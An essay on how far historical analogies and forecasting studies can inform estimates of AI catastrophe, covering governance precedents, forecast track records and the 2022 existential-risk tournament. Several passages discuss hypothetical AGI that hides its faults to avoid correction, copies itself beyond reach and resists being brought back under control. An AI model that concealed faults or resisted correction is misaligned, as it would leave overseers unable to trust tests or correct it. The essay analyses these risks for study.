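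Nuclear weapons and nuclear power also have quite different histories. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare accidents with ordinary AI products to those in nuclear power. Countries raced to build bombs, but they didn't race in the same way to run reactors carelessly, because a country that did so would have suffered most of the harm itself. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious gap, because armed forces buy AI from the same companies that sell it to the public, and a government worried about a military rival may not want to slow those companies down.

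### Four technologies and how governments handled them

Michael Vermeer of RAND compared AI with a wider range of technologies in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024): nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The first four columns below follow his ratings, and the last summarises his account of the results.

| Technology | Serious safety or security risks | Both civilian and military uses | Hard for newcomers to develop | Physical things to control | What happened |
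|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ten states acquired weapons, far fewer than American leaders had feared |
| The internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes | The American government paid for the early work, then let private bodies run it |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No | American export controls largely collapsed within a few years of 1996 |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No, as of 1975 | No | Yes | Scientists kept to a pause in the 1970s, but one broke the rules on editing human embryos in 2018 |

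For Vermeer, the right precedent for governing AI depends on how AI turns out. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track, he would borrow from nuclear governance. If it poses little risk, the internet is a better precedent. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he would look to genetic engineering, where researchers agreed on shared rules, and he treats encryption as a warning against heavy-handed controls.

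A government that restricted AI models the way the United States once restricted encryption could weaken its own defences. The American government limited the strength of the encryption that companies could sell abroad, so engineers wrote a deliberately weak "export-grade" option into common standards. Determined foreigners got strong encryption anyway, while the weak option left security holes that lasted for decades. In 2023, researchers found flaws connected with this practice in a radio standard that emergency services use.

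The internet's entry in the table shows why it is risky to choose a historical model for AI early. Vermeer rates the internet's risks as low because its founders saw no obvious danger to human safety or national security, but criminals later used it for phishing and much else. He connects this history with the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can easily change a new technology but can't yet see its effects, and by the time they can, changing it is difficult and expensive. Someone who puts AI in the low-risk group today could also be missing dangers that will only become visible later.

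Vermeer chose these four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments had handled them. Four cases picked for that reason can't show how often governments succeed, but they do suggest that agreement matters a great deal. The 1970s pause in genetic engineering worked because a small group of researchers shared the same worry. A proposed pause in AI research failed in 2023, when even many of its signatories ignored it.

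### A precedent for every part

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, by James Miller, accepts that superintelligence has never existed, but breaks its danger into thirteen parts and finds historical cases of each.

One part of the risk from advanced AI, the danger of giving power to a force that is supposed to obey, has a precedent in the Janissaries. From the Middle Ages, Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and raised them in barracks as an elite infantry. Officially they were the sultan's slaves, with no outside ties to compete for their loyalty. This worked very well for generations. Later the Janissaries became rich and powerful, killed a sultan who wanted reform and stopped another from modernising the army. Mahmud II destroyed them in 1826. The parallel with training an AI system to be loyal is fairly close, because the sultans had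 tried hard to shape the Janissaries' aims and eventually failed.

Another part is speed. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital made an error in a software update, and old test code on one server began placing senseless orders. Staff were watching, but they took 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost $440 million. Human supervision did not prevent the loss because the program placed orders faster than anyone could diagnose the fault.

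Each case shows that one kind of failure is possible. A takeover by AI would need several of these failures together, and precedents for the individual failures are little evidence of how likely the combination is. Suppose a takeover requires four steps, each of which has a precedent. The chance of all four is about 6% if each step has a 50% chance of following from the one before, and about 66% if each has a 90% chance, and Miller's cases are compatible with either figure.

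The combination could also be worse than any of the cases, because whatever ended each of those disasters might be missing. Staff could shut down Knight's program because, although it was fast, it had no aims of its own and did nothing to stop them. The Janissaries had aims of their own, but they acted at human speed, and a sultan could eventually raise other troops against them. Splitting the danger into familiar parts therefore makes it easier to believe in, but harder to see how unlikely or how severe the combination may be.

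Miller's selection is open to the same objection as LeCun's list of silly fears. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* is about hired forces that turned on their employers, so it leaves out the Swiss soldiers who have guarded the popes for most of the time since 1506 without seizing the papacy. A commenter under the essay, who appears to be Miller, agrees that it would have been stronger if it had included successful defences. One of its examples is also ambiguous. Napoleon sent Polish soldiers to Haiti to put down a slave revolt, and some of them deserted or joined the rebels when they understood what they were fighting for. Those soldiers did disobey their employer, but most people today would be glad that they did.

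### Which features would be new?

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for a catastrophe caused by superhuman AGI, while granting that such a system is "in a real sense unprecedented". History can still apply to an unprecedented system, because a new feature invalidates a historical inference only if the old outcome depended on that feature's absence. Four features come up most often in this debate.

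Generality is the least new of the four, since electricity and computers also have uses almost everywhere. But earlier machines always left people plenty of work that the machines couldn't do, and workers who lost one job could eventually find another. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to continue, because people will move to tasks that AI has not yet taken over. That inference would fail, at least for office jobs, if an AI system could do nearly all intellectual work. What we know about harms in one field would still apply, because a bank, for example, can block a suspicious payment without knowing what else the software behind it can do.

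Software has copied itself since before Cohen's viruses, and worms later spread across whole networks this way. An AGI would be new because each copy could plan and do skilled work. Nuclear weapons spread slowly because they need rare materials and large factories, so their history would not show that an AGI would spread slowly too. Aviation history would also be a poor guide to withdrawing a dangerous AGI. The authorities could ground every Comet after the crashes, but nobody can be sure of finding every copy of a program that has escaped onto other people's computers. The lessons of fighting worms would still apply, such as repairing known flaws quickly and keeping important networks separate. The number of copies running at once would still depend on the supply of chips and electricity.

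An AI that acted on aims of its own would differ more seriously from earlier technologies. Finding and fixing faults over time has worked partly because faults don't change when people look for them. The metal around a Comet airliner's windows cracked in the same way whether or not engineers were watching. If an AI hid its faults to avoid correction, successful tests would be weaker evidence of safety than they are for aircraft. The history of supervising people would become more relevant, because people do hide their aims, and firms and armies have learned to divide authority and check accounts. It is unclear how well those methods would work on an AI more intelligent than its supervisors. Lessons from the conduct of technology companies, such as AOL's choice to put growth ahead of security, would apply whatever aims the AI had.

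Machines have helped to design better machines for a long time, but engineers did most of the thinking. If AI systems did nearly all of it, the past pace of progress might stop being a guide to the future pace. Suppose the first generation of such systems takes 12 months to develop. Each generation makes research s times faster, but the next improvement is also d times harder to find. The time needed for a generation that comes n steps after the first is then:

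12 × (d ÷ s)ⁿ months

Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research twice as fast. If the problems get no harder, the next generations take 6 months, 3 months and so on, and any number of them would fit within two years. If the problems also become twice as hard each time, every generation takes 12 months. If they become three times as hard, progress slows down, with the second generation taking 18 months and the third 27. In reality, training runs and experiments take time, so the intervals could not keep shrinking forever.

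The history of computing offers some evidence about d, because researchers have often found that each improvement takes more effort than the last. It offers very little about s, because until recently people did almost all the research. Self-improvement is therefore the feature most likely to undermine the inference that there will be decades to adjust. Even if it does, some of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe would remain. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent systems to help cut red tape, but a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years would still take at least that long.

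## How accurate are forecasts made from historical comparisons?

Experts who compare a new dispute with past ones forecast its outcome better than experts who rely on judgement alone, but in the main test of the method they were still wrong more than half the time. Published accuracy rates for technology forecasts range from under 10% to nearly 90%, largely because people score the forecasts differently. Nobody can yet score a forecast of an AI catastrophe, and the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts has been almost unrelated to how much risk they expect from AI.

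### How comparisons mislead

In 1938 Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, and many people concluded that countries should stand up to aggressors early. Many Americans drew the opposite lesson from the Vietnam War. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether irrelevant reminders of such events could change people's advice. He asked 42 political science students to read about an invented international crisis. Some read a version with details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in railway boxcars, while others read about refugees in small boats, which recalled Vietnam. Students who read the Second World War version favoured stronger intervention by the United States than those who read the Vietnam version.

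Experienced people made the same kind of mistake when Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional.

Governments have relied heavily on analogies too. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) recounts the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong's 1992 conclusion that most of the early American decisions in Vietnam rested on forecasts drawn from analogies. Many officials compared Vietnam with Korea, where American troops had kept the South from falling. George Ball, a senior diplomat, objected in 1964 that South Korea, unlike South Vietnam, had had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, but his colleagues mostly kept the comparison. Khong pointed out that officials argued from the same analogies in private,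 which suggests that they weren't using them only to defend decisions they had already made.

A single case can mislead even when it is relevant. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied only on the British port of Milford Haven, which they considered the most comparable site. Critics said Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

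The first case that comes to mind is also likely to be unusual. In the experiments in *The least likely of times* (2005), people asked to recall any instance of an event chose one just as atypical as those chosen by people asked for an atypical instance. But only the first group then made extreme forecasts of how they would feel about a future event. The second group knew their example was unusual and apparently allowed for it.

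### A more careful method

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, designed a simple procedure to stop experts from settling on the first convenient case:

1. An organiser writes a short, neutral description of the situation and lists its possible outcomes.
2. The organiser recruits experts, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many similar past cases as possible.
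4. The expert lists the similarities and differences, rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and notes which listed outcome matches how it ended.
5. The organiser applies a fixed rule to get the forecast, such as taking the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

The experts supply the cases, but the rule makes the forecast, because experts often know useful things without being good at combining them.

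Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, mostly disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Random guesses would have been right 28% of the time. Experts using unaided judgement made 106 forecasts and were right 32% of the time on average. The 97 forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, rising to 60% for experts who could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Discussing the problem with other people did not improve accuracy.

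Accuracy varied widely from case to case. Structured analogies were right 92% of the time about the dam, compared with 50% for unaided experts. They were right only 8% of the time about the takeover, where random guesses would have been right 25% of the time, and they did worse than unaided judgement about the nurses.

Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random, so those who could think of analogies might have known more. But experts who were asked for analogies and could think of none made slightly more accurate unaided forecasts than experts who were not asked, which counts against this explanation.

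In a companion study, unaided experts' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Their high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and their low-confidence forecasts 41% of the time, according to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had a similar experience when he worked with a small team on a new school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member to think of comparable teams. The man recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years, but he had not used this knowledge until he was asked. The project took eight years.

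This evidence supports using past cases only for situations that resemble many earlier ones, such as pay disputes and curriculum projects, of which there have been thousands. Structured analogies did best when forecasters had direct experience to draw on, and nobody has direct experience of an AGI.

### Long-range forecasts of technology

Most technology forecasts rest on trends and expert knowledge rather than comparisons with particular past cases, but their record can still show whether people can forecast 20 or more years ahead at all.

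In one of the more encouraging studies, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including an adventure novel. They asked ten senior US Army scientists to score the forecasts' accuracy, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

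The scoring was fairly generous. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to judge and gave partial credit. They counted a technology as available if any country had a fully tested prototype by 2020, even if no army used it. Counting every forecast that was at least half right as correct raised the score to 81%, and counting every forecast that had pointed to a promising line of research raised it to 89%.

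Another study, by Fye and colleagues, found that only 14% of technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead succeeded. To succeed, a forecast had to get the date roughly right, so an event predicted in 20 years had to happen between 14 and 26 years after the forecast. A forecaster could therefore do well by Kott and Perconti's standard and fail by this one, and anyone planning for AGI needs to know which standard a quoted score refers to.

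Kott and Perconti also acknowledge that they did not count technologies nobody predicted, so forecasters were not marked down for overlooking an important weapon. Even a high score is therefore little evidence against the argument from unforeseen harms, which is about what forecasters leave out.

### Were past futurists fine or hopeless?

In 2022 two writers examined the record of famous futurists and reached very different conclusions. One was Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, who had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. His article *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* responded to people who dismiss forecasts about advanced AI because past thinkers were bad at predicting the future. He had a research firm, Arb Research, score predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert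 Heinlein, chosen because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

The table shows the marks for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky left the unclear cases out of his percentages. The last column shows the results if those cases all count as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Score without unclear cases | Score with unclear cases as wrong |
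|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The programmer Dan Luu graded predictions by futurists from a Wikipedia list much more strictly. He judged each prediction exactly as written, counted near misses as wrong, and gave no score to anything too vague to be false. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, although his admirers had credited him with 86%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon scored 10%.

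Luu accused Karnofsky of rounding up. By Luu's standard, the science fiction writers' scores would fall between the last two columns of the table, or lower, because he also rejected some predictions that Arb had graded as right. In one of these, the writer had only asked whether computers might make sport less interesting. Luu still thought the three writers would do significantly better than the futurists he had graded himself.

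They also disagreed about Kurzweil's record. Karnofsky called it somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", relying on two studies in which volunteers rated Kurzweil's predictions on a scale from true to false. Luu pointed out that the volunteers had skipped many predictions, so their ratings could not simply be added up. When he instead averaged the ratings for each of the 105 predictions about 2019, only three averages rounded to "true".

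Luu's standard is better for deciding whether to rely on a specific claim, since someone planning for 2019 gains little from a prediction that comes true in 2030. But strict marking can hide a good general understanding. Luu gave the software engineer Steve Yegge 50% for nine predictions as written, but said Yegge would have scored seven or eight out of nine with credit for being right about the direction of change.

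A score also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan won all 23 of his bets, mostly by betting against people who had made unlikely claims. Betting this way takes good judgement but would rarely give early warning of a major change. When Arb considered only difficult predictions, Clarke was right on 14 of 24 and Heinlein on 1 of 17.

Karnofsky argued that even a record like Asimov's would be good enough to justify taking forecasts of transformative AI seriously. That is reasonable if it means investigating them. But Asimov's record doesn't give any particular forecast about AI a 44% chance of being right, because his predictions were mostly about other things and AI forecasts come from other people.

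Luu found that the people who predicted well knew their subject in detail and examined their own mistakes, while those who predicted badly tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything. He admits he chose the successful predictors from memory, which could have biased this comparison. If he is right, someone who knows how AI systems and companies work should predict better than someone who applies one historical pattern to every technology.

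### The 2022 tournament

The largest systematic attempt to forecast the dangers of AI ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people. Eighty were "superforecasters", who had excellent records on questions that usually resolve within two years, and 89 were experts, including about 30 on AI. The participants worked in teams, explained their reasoning, and could win money for being accurate and persuasive.

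In the write-up of the AI results by Hadshar and the institute, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave 12%. For extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the experts' was 3%.

People who gave low figures argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard because millions live in remote places, and that people would defend themselves and avoid giving AI control of critical systems. People who gave high figures replied that companies would hand over control because it was efficient, and that a hostile system might have to succeed only once. Neither side changed the other's mind much in the four months they had to discuss this. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger,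 Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody could prove them wrong for decades.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions they rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other participants would say. The people who were best at this gave lower estimates of risk. Their success might be a sign of good judgement, but superforecasters often discuss forecasts with one another, which gave them an advantage in guessing each other's answers.

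The experts may not have been typical of their fields. Readers of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out.

Estimates of very small probabilities depend heavily on how people are asked for them. In a separate survey, members of the public put the probability of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible to this effect, but nobody had tested them.

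### How the short-term forecasts turned out

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be marked by 2025. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. Four questions covered how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%. AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold standard in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

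The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the scored questions. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's, but still did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. This seriously limits the use of such scores for judging forecasts of catastrophe, because someone who predicts no catastrophe every year will have a perfect record until one happens.

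### What do these errors imply about catastrophe?

The forecasters' errors suggest that they predicted powerful AI would arrive later than it will. This weakens any low estimate of the probability of catastrophe that depends on AGI being far away, but there are other reasons for a low estimate.

The tournament's follow-up survey gives a rough idea of how much the timing mattered. The superforecasters who answered it had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but they raised it to 1% when asked to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%. Under that assumption, the experts' estimate was about six times as high as the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what would happen once AGI existed. The comparison is rough because the questions defined extinction slightly differently.

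The errors might also affect the answer to that second question. If AGI arrives sooner, people will have less time to prepare, and a system that is unexpectedly good at mathematics could also be unexpectedly good at evading control. But better AI could also help researchers find faults. None of the 38 marked questions tested which effect is larger.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so trusting the most accurate forecasters does little to settle how large that risk is. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), even Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who helped to develop forecasting tournaments, consider them poorly suited to such risks, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term indicators are hard to find. More of the tournament's questions will resolve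 in 2030.

### A procedure for using history

These results suggest a fairly simple way to use history in a forecast about AI:

1. Define the outcome, and write down several past cases before choosing any.
2. Include cases that ended badly and cases that ended well.
3. State what caused each outcome, and why the same cause might operate with AI.
4. List the differences that could break this connection.
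5. Combine the result with direct study of AI systems.
6. Write down what evidence would raise or lower the estimate.

Green and Armstrong's test supports listing several cases and their differences. Hirt and Markman's *Multiple Explanation* (1995) supports including cases that ended differently. In its three experiments, people made less biased judgements after considering any plausible alternative outcome, not just the opposite of the one they expected. Gilovich found that an irrelevant resemblance can change people's advice, which is why causes matter. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, so it is best to regard it as a way to avoid known mistakes.

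### Trying it on loss of control

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how likely people are to lose control of an AGI. The forecaster starts with six cases and notes how long people took to correct each problem once it was visible.

| Case | Time to correct | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's faulty trading program | 45 minutes | The firm ran the program itself and was losing money |
| Comet airliners | About three months after the first crash of 1954 | The authorities could ground every aircraft |
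| Leaded petrol in the United States | About 50 years | Sellers made money, and the harm was gradual |
| Phishing | More than 30 years so far | Criminals adapted, and companies were slow to add defences |
| The Janissaries | Generations | They were armed and killed a sultan who tried to reform them |
| British colonisation of Australia | Never reversed | The colonists were much stronger |

People acted fastest when one organisation could switch the technology off and had a strong reason to. They were slow when somebody profited from the harm, and slower still when the other side could fight back. The same could plausibly be true of AI. The makers of an AGI that misbehaved openly and did not resist might correct it within hours if they ran the only copy and were losing money, but correction could take decades if thousands of firms had copies and were profiting from them. This range is very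 wide, but the historical comparisons are still useful because they show what would make correction faster.

The cases provide no such range for an AGI that resists, because only the Janissaries and the colonists resisted by force, and two human examples can't show how often a resisting system would win. The cases also can't show whether an AGI would misbehave openly before it was strong enough to resist.

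A simple formula shows why these gaps matter. Let w be the chance that early failures give people a clear warning, i the chance that they fail to act on it in time, and r the chance that they lose control if they had no warning or failed to act. Assuming that acting in time prevents the loss, the chance of losing control is:

r × [w × i + (1 − w)]

History is most informative about i. Suppose the forecaster looks at cases such as phishing and leaded petrol and estimates that i is between 20% and 60%. That range is only a judgement, because the cases are not a fair sample. With no information about w and r, the answer could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

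Suppose experiments on AI systems showed that w was at least 90%. With i at 60%, the chance of losing control would be at most 64%, because 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64. If other research showed that r was at most 10%, the upper limit would fall to 6.4%. Better historical evidence would then be useful too, because lowering i to 20% would reduce the limit to 2.8%. These numbers are invented, and no existing research comes close to establishing w or r. METR has doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which is a reason not to assume that w is high.

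The last step is to decide what would change the estimate. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

In this example, the forecaster could lower the estimate if independent investigators reliably found bad aims that developers had secretly trained test models to hide, especially if this kept working as the models became more capable. The forecaster should raise it if a company discovered that one of its models had been concealing serious misbehaviour for months, which would suggest a lower w, or if a company kept selling a system after a clear warning, which would suggest a higher i.
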